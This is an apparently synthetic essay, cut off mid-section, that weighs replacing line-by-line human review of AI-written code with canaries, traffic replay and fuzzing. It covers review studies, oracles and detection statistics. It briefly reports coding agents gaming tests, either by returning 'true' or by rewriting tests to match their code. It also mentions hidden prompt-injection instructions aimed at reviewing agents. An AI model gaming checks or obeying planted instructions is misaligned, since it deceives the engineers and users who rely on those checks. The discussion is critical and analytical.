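# Checking AI-written code by running it in production: canary releases, traffic replay and fuzzing in place of line-by-line human review

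## The proposal and the argument for it

Checking code in production means deciding whether to keep a new version of a program by watching how it behaves under real or nearly real use. "Production" means the live system that users depend on. Companies have worked this way for years, normally as a second safeguard after a colleague has read the new code. Some teams now propose to stop reading the code because AI systems write it faster than people can read it, and a few have already stopped.

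### How a change reaches users

A change is a set of edits to a program that its author proposes for release together. Programmers also call it a diff or a pull request. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the process at one large company. The author submits the change with a description and a test plan, then asks one or more colleagues to review it. In line-by-line review, a person reads the edited code, comments on it, and approves or rejects it, often after several rounds of revision. Automated tests run the program on prepared examples and compare the results with those expected. Once the change has passed, engineers merge it into the shared codebase and release it first to a small part of the live system and then, in stages, to everyone. They watch logs and other measurements during the release. If something goes wrong, they return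 live traffic to the previous version (a rollback).

A coding agent can now take the author's place on this path. A coding agent is any AI system that writes, runs and revises code through tools with little step-by-step human direction. Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, describe it as a loop in which a model proposes an action, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action, until it submits the work or the run ends. The resulting change joins the same review queue as any other change.

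A fault is a mistake in the code, and a failure is the wrong behaviour that the fault causes when the code runs. Suppose a shop's program divides the price of an order by the number of items in it. The fault is there from the first day, but the program fails only when somebody submits an empty order. Someone reading the code can find the fault directly, whereas a runtime check, meaning any test that judges a change by what the program does when it runs, can detect only the failure. A runtime check also needs an oracle, which is a way to decide whether the observed behaviour is right or wrong. An oracle can be as crude as a rule that the program must not crash, or much more precise, such as a list of correct answers.

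The proposal relies mainly on three runtime checks: canary releases, traffic replay and fuzzing. In a canary release, engineers send a small share of live traffic, perhaps one request in a hundred, to the new version while the old version serves the rest. They compare error rates, response times and similar measurements between the two before sending more traffic to the new version.

Traffic replay sends recorded production requests to the new version and compares its responses with the old version's. Users don't receive the new version's responses during replay, so a wrong response doesn't mislead them.

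Fuzzing runs a program on a large number of automatically generated inputs, often malformed ones, while other software monitors it for crashes and similar failures. It requires no users or recorded traffic, and it can test inputs that no customer has sent yet.

### Why the question arose

Adams and colleagues report that in a single year at Meta, the number of significant lines in each change merged by a person grew by 105.9%, and the number of changes each developer made per month grew by 51%. They attribute more than 80% of the rise in the number of changes to coding agents. Together, the two increases give each developer's colleagues roughly three times as many lines to read. This estimate is rough because the line count covers only changes that people merged themselves. Over the same year, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes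 waiting for review.

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026) looked for the same pattern across hundreds of companies. They used records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, to compare firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that adopted them late or not at all. In their August 2026 version, which covers 718 firms, coding agents raised lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%. Finished work, measured by tasks that teams marked as resolved, showed no statistically significant rise, and the data rule out a rise larger than 12%. A revision dated 14 November covers 655 firms, with data to August 2026. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) reports the revision's main results. Lines of code rose 44%, pull requests rose 35.7%, resolved tasks rose 13.7% (which the economists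 call borderline), and the time from submission to approval rose 56.1%.

The economists' model projects that software output will grow 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its present pace, and 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding does. That gap is a reason to shorten the review queue, but Woodruff, who writes about software design, thinks doing so would be a mistake. More code is arriving while bug reports have not changed significantly, and Woodruff infers that reviewers are catching the additional bugs and sending the code back. That is plausible, but the paper contains no data on outages, as Woodruff admits, and it cannot show what would have happened if the same firms had relied on runtime checks instead.

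Other data also show a gap between writing code and releasing it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) attributes the gap to human bottlenecks later in the process. According to the summary of its results in *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026), autonomous agents raised the number of commits (saved edits) by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30% among more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. Demirer and colleagues put the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25. At this low value, extra AI effort adds little to the final output unless human effort also grows. But the estimate describes production as firms organise it today, with people still checking the code, and advocates of runtime checks want to change that arrangement.

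Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say...*, reports on a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom completed it. Review capacity was the single biggest bottleneck in delivering software according to 45%, a finding that suits the survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. Some 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But 58% said they understood the intent of such code and not every detail, and 11% said they were mostly checking that it ran and passed its tests, which means their manual review is already a weak form of runtime check.

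It is less clear whether reviewers with heavier workloads review more carefully or less. At the firms in the November revision, comments per change rose by 38.6%. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers in 103 repositories and found that reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. The same change appeared among 228 developers in repositories without agents, so Awan attributes it to a wider trend rather than the agents. Companies that pay for engineering analytics are presumably more disciplined than most, which may explain some of the difference between the findings.

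### The argument in four premises

The case for replacing line-by-line review with runtime checks comes down to this:

1. People cannot read code as fast as agents write it, and their reading catches fewer faults than its defenders suppose.
2. The faults that matter show themselves when the code runs.
3. The harm that users suffer before anyone detects a failure is small, and the team can undo it.
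4. Whatever else review provides, a team can get in other ways.

Conclusion: a team can stop reading changes line by line and accept or reject them on the evidence of runtime checks.

Different advocates supply different parts of the argument. Aleti, Hoda and colleagues (2026) support the claim about reading speed in *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers*. They argue that developers cannot feasibly inspect everything agents produce, and that requiring them to try leads to overload and fatigue. They propose treating deployed code as provisional and having AI agents monitor its behaviour in production for as long as it runs. This would extend review beyond merging while keeping the reading done beforehand. The other half of premise 1, that readers miss a good deal, rests on studies of what reviewers find.

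Even if both halves of premise 1 are true, they do not justify relying on runtime checks by themselves, because a team that cannot read all its code could write less of it. Woodruff recommends generating half as much code, capping the size of each change, and having authors review their own generated code first. The proposal therefore depends on runtime checks being good enough in their own right, which premises 2 and 3 address.

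*The Kitchen Loop* (2026) states premise 2 most boldly, proposing tests so rigorous that the code can remain a black box. These tests compare outcomes with real-world state that the code's author cannot fake, and they exclude unit tests (small tests of individual pieces of code) written by the agent that wrote the code. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) provides counterexamples. Among the developers it covers, only people who had set aside time to read the code caught certain problems that a working demonstration had not revealed. These included out-of-date packages, a mismatch between what a program's server side and its user-facing side expected of each other, and a fix that silently disabled checks on user input.

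These cases are weaker evidence against premise 2 than they first appear, because a demonstration is among the weakest runtime checks. Replaying real requests might well have exposed the mismatch, and fuzzing might have exposed the missing input checks. An out-of-date package is harder to catch, because it can work correctly on every request until an attacker exploits a known vulnerability in it. Whether premise 2 is true therefore depends on which inputs the check runs and which errors the oracle can detect.

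Premise 3 justifies exposing users to faults at all. If one customer in a hundred sees a broken page for ten minutes before a rollback, many companies would accept that in exchange for faster releases. They would feel differently about a leaked medical record, because a rollback can't undo the leak.

Bhati lists other benefits of review besides finding defects: design alignment, security, knowledge transfer, ownership, maintainability and accountability. Adams and colleagues add that engineers at Meta keep to higher standards because they know a peer will look at their code. Accountability seems the hardest of these benefits to get without review. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) discusses a company where no human reviewed the code or wrote the test that validated it, and notes that "existing legal frameworks assume someone, somewhere, looked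 at the work." The LeadDev respondents disagreed about who is accountable when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it; 48% chose the person who requested the change and 14% the person who approved it.

### The strong form and the moderate form

In the strong form of the proposal, no human reads any code. StrongDM, the company in the Stanford discussion, sells software for controlling access to computer systems. Its co-founder McCarthy (2026) states the rule in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." People write specifications and scenarios, and agents write code and run it against them until the results are satisfactory. Willison (2026), who had seen a demonstration of the team's work, connects it in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* with the "Dark Factory", Dan Shapiro's name for the level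 of AI adoption at which nobody even looks at the code. The checks McCarthy describes mostly run before release, against imitations of outside services, so a team can adopt the strong form without relying on canaries.

In the moderate form, people read only the risky changes. Bhati argues that a high-risk change may need independent automated analysis, tests by people and machines, a review by the code's owner and a canary, while a low-risk edit to documentation needs far less. Wang (2026), in *Code review bottlenecks*, describes how the software company Assembled adopted a version of this. After its engineers started using coding agents, the median wait for a first review rose from 3.5 hours to over 16, and the company built an automated reviewer that approves low-risk changes. Meta also approves low-risk changes automatically, on a much larger scale.

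The moderate form is easier to defend because it needs premises 2 to 4 to hold only for the changes that nobody reads. But it also requires a person or tool to sort the changes correctly before anyone has read them. In the LeadDev survey, 68% said that reviewers do not consistently know which changes need deeper scrutiny. Which changes count as risky also depends on the setting. Osmani (2026) points out in *Agentic Code Review* that someone working alone on a program nobody uses faces a different problem from a team maintaining a decade-old application.

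### The compiler analogy

Hardly anyone now reads machine code before shipping a program, because people have good grounds to trust the compiler, which translates what a programmer writes into the instructions a processor executes. When FORTRAN brought compilers into wide use in the 1950s, they replaced much of the machine code that people had written by hand, and checking every generated instruction became less practical as programs grew. Ferris and Bonilla trace the methods that provided assurance instead: mathematical proofs of correctness in the 1960s, standard test suites in the 1970s, methods for validating each translation separately in the 1990s, and later fully verified compilers and random testing that compares the output of several compilers. The argument is that the code agents write is the new machine code, and that better checks will make reading it unnecessary too.

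Ferris and Bonilla themselves treat the analogy as limited. A compiler starts from source code, which fixes exactly what the program must do. An agent starts from a request that is usually incomplete, and must guess the rest. Unlike a compiler, it may also modify the tests meant to judge its work. McCarthy ran into this early on. Agents passed narrowly written tests with code that simply returned "true", and they could rewrite a test stored alongside the code to match whatever the code did. The analogy fits best where the agent has something as exact as source code to work from. *Toward an Agentic Infused Software Ecosystem* (2026) notes that the leading recent results in fully automated development had either an existing application to copy or a complete formal specification, and it regards the need for one or the other as a serious obstacle to using the approach at large scale.

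## What human reviewers find, and what else review does

The figures from Meta and other companies support the first half of premise 1, that people cannot read code as fast as agents write it. The second half is that human reviewers catch fewer faults than defenders of review suppose. The main studies of that claim all predate coding agents. They examined people reviewing human-written code, and agents may make different mistakes.

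### From inspection meetings to pull requests

Formal code review dates from 1976, when Fagan, an engineer at IBM, published a procedure called the inspection. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) describes how it worked. A trained moderator led a small team with assigned roles. The team heard an overview of the code, studied it individually, then met to check it against written checklists. Afterwards, they confirmed that the programmer had fixed every problem. Fagan reported that inspections could find most errors before testing began, in some cases up to 80%.

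Inspection meetings took a lot of time, and in the 1990s researchers began to doubt their value. Votta found that inspectors discovered most defects while preparing alone. Johnson and Tjahjono found no significant difference in defect detection between inspections with and without a meeting. Open-source projects such as Apache and the Linux kernel, whose contributors could not meet, reviewed changes by email. Google introduced an internal review tool called Mondrian in 2006, and GitHub made the pull request popular after its launch in 2008.

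In what researchers call modern code review, one or more colleagues read a change when they have time and leave comments in a review tool. Almost all the Microsoft teams in *Code Reviewing in the Trenches* (2019) required a review before accepting code, and Google says its own rule covers essentially every change. When choosing projects for *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects* (2014), Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues examined more than 30 open-source projects that claimed to review every change and found only two that did.

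Fagan's 80% figure therefore applies to a much heavier review process than the one coding agents are now overloading, and the evidence on the lighter process is less favorable.

### What reviewers comment on

In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) compared what Microsoft staff wanted from review with what they got. They watched and interviewed 17 developers, classified 570 review comments from 200 discussion threads, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. Finding defects was the main motive for 44% of each surveyed group. Yet only 14% of the comments concerned defects, while 29% concerned improvements such as making code more readable or deleting unused parts. Of the 78 comments about defects, 65 dealt with logic errors, most of them simple, such as an overlooked special case, and five dealt with security.

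Bacchelli and Bird think that reviewers often don't understand the change well enough to do better. Programmers rated finding defects as the purpose of review that requires the most understanding. Some 91% said unfamiliar files take them longer to review, and 82% said people who know the files give different feedback, which they mostly described as deeper. Some interviewees admitted that they look only for obvious bugs in other people's code.

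This explanation is a problem for anyone who wants people to review agents' work the same way. Microsoft's reviewers got some of the context they lacked by asking the author, and in 20% to 40% of cases they talked in person. When an agent has written the code, the person who requested it may know little more about it than the reviewer does.

*Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, a two-page paper by Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford (2015), also at Microsoft, reports that about 15% of review comments point to a possible defect and at least 50% concern long-term maintainability. Code authors judged 33% of a reviewer's comments useful when the reviewer was new to that part of the code, but about 67% by the reviewer's third review there. Comments were also less useful on changes that touched 20 or more files.

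The paper's title goes further than these figures support, because they measure the share of comments that are about defects, not the share of defects that reviewers catch. If 150 of 1,000 comments identify real faults, reviewers may have caught most of the faults in the code (150 of 160) or only a tenth of them (150 of 1,500). The blog Entropic Thoughts makes a similar objection and cites an older estimate that review finds an additional 60% of defects for 15% more time.

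Other researchers have confirmed that most defects found in code review concern maintainability. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, classified 388 defects from nine industrial reviews and 371 from 23 student reviews. They counted anything the review team agreed was a shortfall in quality, so a badly named variable and a crash each counted as one defect. About 75% of the defects did not affect the program's visible behavior but made the code harder to understand or modify.

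Programmers can ignore review comments, so Beller and colleagues instead classified more than 1,400 edits that programmers made during review. The edits came from two projects, a Java tool for monitoring software quality and a program for simulating molecules. About 75% of the edits again concerned maintainability and 25% concerned function. Programmers discarded between 7% and 35% of review comments, and 10% to 22% of the edits did not come from a written comment.

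Runtime checks can't replace this larger part of review, because badly organised code can run perfectly well and still be slow to change later. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an experiment with two programs that did the same job, in which adding a feature took 28% longer and fixing errors took 36% longer in the program with the worse structure. They also point out that looking for such problems makes little sense in software that nobody will modify again. A team that expects agents to do all the future maintenance might decide to accept messier code, but the experiment timed people and didn't measure how much bad structure slows an agent.

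### How many faults reviewers catch

Researchers can measure a detection rate only on code whose faults they already know. *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment...*, a Berkeley dissertation, reports such an experiment, which Edmundson and colleagues published separately in 2013. The researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application for security problems. It contained seven known vulnerabilities of three common types, and no developer found all seven. Effectiveness was low overall and varied widely among reviewers, and neither experience nor education predicted it. Reviewers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of their apparent skill may have been a greater willingness to report problems.

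This is good evidence against relying on a single reviewer for security. It is weaker evidence about ordinary review, because the developers were unfamiliar with the application, and at Microsoft unfamiliarity made review comments shallow.

Studies of real projects suggest that review improves the released software. Bavota and Russo (2015), in *Four Eyes Are Better Than Two*, cite research in which components with a high share of reviewed changes tended to need less fixing after release. Doğan, who also studies code review, reports that McIntosh and colleagues examined the histories of three open-source projects and found that commits with little reviewer participation were more likely to have defects after release. These findings are correlations, and a team that reviews carefully probably also tests carefully, so some of the benefit may come from the testing.

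Reviewers also do worse when they hurry. According to figures collected by Entropic Thoughts, a reviewer finds roughly one defect every ten minutes during the first hour of the day, provided they read no more than about 50 lines in each ten minutes. The lecture slides *Code Review* recommend a slower pace, at most 200 lines an hour, and warn that most people tend to go faster. Czerwonka and colleagues report that reviewers spend an average of six hours a week on review. At 200 to 300 lines an hour, that is enough to read 1,200 to 1,800 lines a week properly. If a team's agents produce more than this for each available reviewer, the team can let the queue grow, hurry the reading or leave some of the code unread.

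This evidence supports premise 1 fairly well. Reviewers can read only so fast, and modern review catches faults less reliably than the people who practise it believe. However, the research gives no general detection rate for modern review, so it could still catch a good share of faults.

### Review of agent-written changes

Newer data cover changes written by agents, but they measure whether people review the changes and for how long, and contain little information about what reviewers find. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), at Carnegie Mellon University, collected the full pull-request histories of public GitHub projects for *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written changes that projects merged had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as the steady rate for changes written by people. Developers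 seem to have merged agents' work without human review at first, then started treating it like work written by people.

In open source, at least, people kept reviewing code as agents became common, but it is harder to tell how thorough the reviews were. Projects merged agents' changes several times faster than people's and discussed them less, even after allowing for their length. For 40.1% of agent-written changes, only the developer who had set the agent to work examined the code; the comparable figure for human-written changes was 21.5%.

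Agarwal and colleagues warn that the direction of such results can depend on how the developer who invoked the agent is classified. Agents' changes receive more independent review than people's changes if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. Both definitions are defensible, since the developer did not write the code but did ask for it and presumably wants it merged.

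They also cite a contrary finding by Yu and colleagues that individual reviewers of agents' work grew laxer over time, approving more and commenting less. The two findings may be compatible, because Yu's concerns how a reviewer behaves after many reviews rather than whether anybody reviewed a change. Projects could be reviewing more of their agents' changes while reading each one less closely. Awan's finding that reviews became faster and more permissive, in repositories with and without agents, is consistent with this explanation.

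Because the counts were inconclusive, Agarwal and colleagues turned to what practitioners say. They built a causal theory from 3,100 blog articles and Reddit threads, which they sorted with the help of language models. Its main claim is that the team's expertise and the way it organises the work determine whether review gets better or worse, rather than AI itself. That is plausible, but it rests on practitioners' opinions, and Agarwal and colleagues offer it as a theory for others to test.

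### The case that human review is redundant

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, takes premise 1 to its conclusion. Monperrus, a researcher at KTH in Stockholm, believes the paper is the first to argue that coding agents should completely displace mandatory human review. It contains no new experiment. The argument runs as follows:

1. Review has four accepted goals: finding defects, enforcing style, passing on knowledge and keeping the team aware of changes. Agents can serve each of them more cheaply and at greater volume.
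2. Having agents write the code while people must review it is a dead end. Reviewers cannot keep up, and they end up approving whatever looks right and passes its tests, so the review gives a false sense of assurance.
3. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review. As agents detect more, the set of defects that only a person would catch shrinks while the cost of the person stays the same. Monperrus thinks that for routine changes the cost already exceeds the benefit.

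Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, novel architecture and regulated code where a named person must answer for the result. An independent reviewing agent would check everything else and call in a person when uncertain.

The second step is the strongest, and the record of human review partly supports it. Reviewers struggled with unfamiliar code long before agents wrote code. But Monperrus supports the specific claim that reviews of agent-written code become rubber stamps by citing the 2015 paper by Czerwonka and colleagues, which is about people reviewing other people's code. The finding by Yu and colleagues would have been better support.

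For evidence of what AI agents can do, Monperrus relies mainly on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems that users reported in open-source Python projects. The best agents went from solving under 2% of them to over 70% by late 2025. An agent solving one of these problems starts from a description of what is wrong, whereas a reviewer has to notice problems that nobody has reported. On reviewing itself, Monperrus cites work in which a model's comments matched the quality of trained reviewers' comments in a significant fraction of cases. Kamalı and colleagues, however, cite a finding that human reviewers assisted by AI raised more minor issues but found no additional serious defects. Coding models have improved quickly, so this finding may not hold for the newest ones.

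Monperrus also notes that if one family of models both writes and reviews the code, it may overlook the vulnerabilities it tends to introduce. Monperrus proposes using several independent reviewing agents, with specialised models for security. An attacker could also hide instructions to the reviewing agent in a comment or a variable name, and Monperrus concedes that no complete defence exists.

Even if all of this works, it supports replacing human reviewers with a machine reviewer, not with canaries, replay and fuzzing. Monperrus's reviewing agent still reads the code before release, so it can find faults that have not yet caused a failure and flag poor structure. A team that relies on runtime checks alone loses both abilities, so it cannot use Monperrus's conclusion to justify dropping human review.

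Review's contribution to detection depends on how many faults it catches that other checks miss, so a low detection rate alone does not show that review is dispensable. Suppose a batch of changes contains 100 faults, of which reviewers catch 20 and runtime checks catch 70. If the runtime checks catch all 20 of the faults that reviewers find, 30 faults reach users with or without review. If they catch none of those 20, only 10 faults reach users when the team does both, and dropping review raises that number to 30.

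Few studies have measured how far the defects found by human reviewers overlap with those found by other methods. The Berkeley dissertation compared nine implementations of one web application and found that manual review and black-box penetration testing, in which a tester attacks the running program without seeing its code, were complementary. *What are code reviews really good for?* summarises a study of seven open-source projects in which automatic methods could accurately detect 38% of the defects found in review. Better tools have probably raised that share. In both studies, though, reading the code revealed defects that the alternatives missed, so a team that wants to stop reading code needs to find out what its reviewers catch that its runtime checks would miss.

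### What review does besides finding faults

According to premise 4, a team can get the other benefits of review in other ways. Bacchelli and Bird asked programmers to rank their reasons for reviewing, several of which were unrelated to defects. Finding a better solution was the main reason for 17%, keeping the team aware of changes for 9%, passing on knowledge for 8% and sharing ownership of the code for 6%. These shares look small because each person could name only one main reason. Sixteen of the 17 developers they interviewed brought up learning without being asked about it.

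Shared understanding is the benefit of review with the most evidence. The newsletter Musings on computer systems describes review as a way to align developers' mental theories of the system. *Modern Code Review*, a 2018 study of Google by Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, found some evidence of this in the company's records. Developers who had joined within the past year typically received more than twice as many comments per change as longer-serving colleagues, and developers had seen noticeably more files by editing and reviewing than by editing alone. Sadowski and colleagues suggest that teaching new developers early means reviewers need to ask fewer questions later.

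The case for human review is weaker on design judgment. Only six of the 78 defect comments at Microsoft concerned high-level issues. Monperrus argues from similar evidence that architecture belongs in design documents and dedicated reviews, since reading changes one at a time rarely protects it. That seems right, given what reviewers usually contribute.

Unlike review's other benefits, accountability and consent don't depend on the reviewer finding anything. The managers at Microsoft wanted transparency, which partly meant that nobody could alter the product "secretly". When review is required, at least two people have agreed to a change, and someone besides the author can be asked about it afterwards. Judging by the 40.1% figure from Carnegie Mellon, this safeguard already seems weaker for agents' work, because often the only person involved is the one who wanted the change.

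A canary release doesn't test whether users have consented to what a change does. Suppose a developer has an agent add code that records more about users than they would expect. Error rates and response times stay normal, so the change passes. Monperrus uses a similar example, admits that agents do not reliably detect such problems, and would leave ethical questions to the people who set the requirements and to monitoring after release. That works only if someone wrote down the relevant requirement beforehand.

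### Whether those benefits need review

Houck, who studies developer productivity at the company DX, and Laycock, chief technology officer of the consultancy Thoughtworks, disagreed about this on a conference panel and then in print. Both accept that agents produce more code than people can realistically review, and both value what teams learn from one another.

Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, fears that organisations will automate review as if its only purpose were to find defects, and lose the shared knowledge, collective ownership and training of junior engineers that it also provides. Houck wants AI to handle routine checks and flag risky changes so that people can use their limited attention for judgment. Developers in Houck's research wanted much the same and did not want AI to merge code by itself. Houck also blames teams for part of reviewers' overload. In a 2016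 Microsoft survey of 911 developers, only 26% said they always wrote a detailed description of the code they submitted.

Laycock (2026), in *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code*, argues that teams shouldn't wait until the code is finished to have the conversations that happen in review. In Laycock's view, engineers should compare solutions before building one, and junior engineers learn more from working beside an experienced colleague than from reading the resulting code. The team can agree on the architecture, then write automated tests, called fitness functions, that check whether the code respects it. Laycock would keep human review for exceptions, such as a fundamental architectural change, code that crosses a sensitive security boundary, or anything the team feels unsure about. Laycock is also unenthusiastic about having an AI agent imitate the human reviewer, because that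 speeds up a ritual without anyone asking what it is for.

Neither Laycock nor Monperrus measures how much people learn under either arrangement. Laycock is persuasive about teaching and choosing between designs, both of which suffer when they happen late. Monperrus makes a similar concession from the other side, recommending pair programming and mentoring to replace the informal conversations that would disappear with human review. Premise 4 is therefore partly true, but pairing and group design sessions take people's time, so a company that drops review to save time will have to spend some of it on them.

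Discussing a change before it is written also can't settle whether the finished code does what the team agreed. Laycock accepts that after a major architectural change, the team might read the code to confirm that it matches the design. With a coding agent, much smaller changes raise the same doubt, because the agent fills in whatever the request left open. Two engineers who plan a feature together, hand it to an agent and don't read the result have agreed to the plan but not to the code the agent wrote.

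## When a fault in running code becomes visible

If those two engineers never read the agent's code, they will discover a departure from their plan only if the program misbehaves and a person or a check detects it. Premise 2 assumes this happens for the faults that matter. Testing researchers have worked out what must happen for a mistake in the code to lead to a detected failure, and how many requests that may take.

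### Four conditions for detection

Suppose a shop gives members $2 off for each item they buy, up to $20 an order. A coding agent writes three lines to calculate the discount:

```
discount = 0
if member: discount = items + 2
return min(discount, 20)
```

The second line should multiply the number of items by 2, but it adds 2 instead. The third line applies the $20 limit by returning whichever number is smaller.

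*Model-driven Test Design* (Johnson-Matthews, 2024), a set of university lecture slides, gives four conditions for observing a failure. The program must reach the faulty code. The fault must infect the program's state by making a value it holds wrong. The wrong value must propagate to an output or to the program's final state. Finally, the tester or oracle must examine the part of the result that is wrong.

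| Order | Correct discount | Discount given | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-member, 5 items | $0 | $0 | The faulty instruction does not run |
| Member, 2 items | $4 | $4 | It runs, but 2 + 2 equals 2 × 2 |
| Member, 30 items | $20 | $20 | It produces 32 instead of 60, and the limit hides the error |
| Member, 5 items | $10 | $7 | The wrong value reaches the customer |

Only the last order produces a wrong result that an oracle could detect. Members get the wrong discount when they buy one item or between 3 and 17 items, but a tester who tried only the first three orders would see correct discounts.

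*An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (2020) describes an early framework by the researcher Voas for estimating the probabilities of the first three conditions: that a piece of code runs, that it corrupts the state, and that it affects the output. If members place 20% of the shop's orders, and 70% of those have an item count that produces a wrong answer, 14% of all orders get the wrong discount.

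Errors often disappear before they reach the output. The same paper lists earlier measurements of this effect, ranging from 7.4% in a study of 19 faults planted in Java programs to 78% in a study of 12 real faults in C programs. The studies defined the effect differently, so the range doesn't give a typical rate, but a correct output is weak evidence that every step that produced it was correct.

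### What an oracle needs to know

The fourth condition is often the hardest to meet. The difficulty of telling correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour for a given input is called the "oracle problem", an oracle being whatever makes that judgement. An ideal oracle would accept all correct behaviour and reject everything else, but real ones generally cannot do both, and they may give a verdict on some behaviours and none on others. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, found that researchers had paid much less attention to this problem than to generating inputs automatically.

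An oracle is a check for whether a program behaved correctly, and the easiest ones to use need no specification. A crash or an invalid use of memory is almost always an error, whatever the program is for, so fuzzing can check for these on inputs that nobody has examined. These checks don't catch a function that miscalculates a discount without crashing. *TinyMonOS* (2026), an account of an operating system written entirely by AI, warns more generally that an oracle that checks only for errors misses defects that produce none.

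A second kind of oracle uses the old version's behaviour. If the agent was only tidying up a function that already multiplied correctly, a comparison would show $10 from the old version and $7 from the new one. But if the member discount is a new feature, the old version gives everyone a $0 discount, so almost every member's order differs whether the new code is right or wrong. Barr and colleagues make a similar distinction: the old version can serve as the oracle for a change that should leave existing behaviour alone, a new feature needs an addition to the oracle, and a changed requirement contradicts the old oracle. The comparison also can't reveal a fault that both versions share.

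Teams can write down invariants, which are conditions that must hold at every moment the program runs. The faults an invariant catches depend on how much of the intended behaviour it describes. The invariant "no discount exceeds $20" never detects the fault in the discount function, because it is true of every order the function handles. A stricter invariant, "no discount exceeds $2 an item", detects the fault only on one-item orders, where the function gives a $3 discount.

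Software can also propose invariants. Barr and colleagues describe Daikon, a tool that runs a program many times and keeps the conditions that no run violated. If Daikon ran only the faulty function, it could treat the wrong discounts as normal. People don't reliably catch such mistakes. In one study of Java programs, they misclassified half of the incorrect invariants that Daikon had inferred.

Another oracle checks whether several answers have the expected relationship to one another, called a metamorphic relation. For example, doubling a small order should double its discount. The faulty function correctly gives $4 for two items, but gives $6 for four items instead of $8. The tester can detect this fault without knowing the correct discount for either order, but must know that the discount should be proportional.

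Aggregate measurements, such as error rates, response times and average order values, need only a baseline for comparison. They work well when a fault slows the service or breaks many requests, but the faulty discount does neither. Even the average discount could look normal. A member who buys one item gets a dollar too much and a member who buys three gets a dollar too little, so the errors cancel if the two kinds of order are equally common.

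If no other check catches a fault, a user's complaint may still reveal it. This requires no preparation by the team, but the user must know what should have happened. A member who receives $12 off ten items may remember the offer and object, while one who receives an extra dollar has little reason to.

Teams could ask agents to write the oracles as well. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026) examined the tests in changes written by coding agents and found that the share of new test files with strong oracles ranged from 18% to 67%, depending on the agent. When the task was to build a feature, only 18.2% of the changes had strong oracles, so many of these tests run the code without checking its answers closely. A strong oracle can also be wrong, because an agent that misreads the offer as "items plus two" will write a test for that result.

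Ferris and Bonilla found similar weaknesses in the checks on a working healthcare platform that an operator without software training had built with agents. Several monitors confirmed that backup steps had run, but not that anyone could restore the data. One audit stopped running without raising an alarm, and one report left checks that returned no result out of its pass rate. The operator responded by deliberately recreating failures and confirming that the tests caught them. This is a good way to test the fourth condition, but only for failures that somebody has already imagined.

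### How many requests it takes

Let p be the probability that a single request meets all four conditions for a particular fault. The probability that the request does not reveal the fault is 1 − p. If requests are independent, the probability that n of them all fail to reveal it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that at least one reveals it is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each request has a one-in-a-million chance of revealing the fault, 100,000 requests have about a 9.5% chance of revealing it, one million have about a 63% chance, and three million have about a 95% chance. A service that handles 1,000 requests a second receives three million in 50 minutes, but a canary that serves 1% of that traffic would need about three and a half days.

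Because p depends on the oracle, the same fault can be easy or impossible to detect. Suppose a fault applies the wrong discount to 14% of orders. Comparing the results with correct answers has a 95% chance of revealing the fault within 20 orders. If the team relies on complaints, and one affected customer in 10,000 complains, it needs about 214,000 orders for the same chance. If the team watches only for crashes, p is zero and no amount of traffic will reveal the fault.

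Teams usually face the reverse question. They don't know which faults exist, and they want to know what a run without failures tells them. Here p is the rate of failures from all faults together. Take the value of p at which n requests would pass without a failure only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

After n requests without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To derive it, let p be the failure rate at which n requests have a 5% chance of all succeeding, so that (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. At any higher failure rate, a run without failures would happen less than 5% of the time. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended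 the rule to surgeons who reported no complications in a series of more than 30 patients.

After 100,000 requests without a failure, a team can estimate that the failure rate is below about 3 in 100,000. On a service with ten million requests a day, that still allows up to about 300 failures a day, though the true rate may be far lower.

### What the rule assumes

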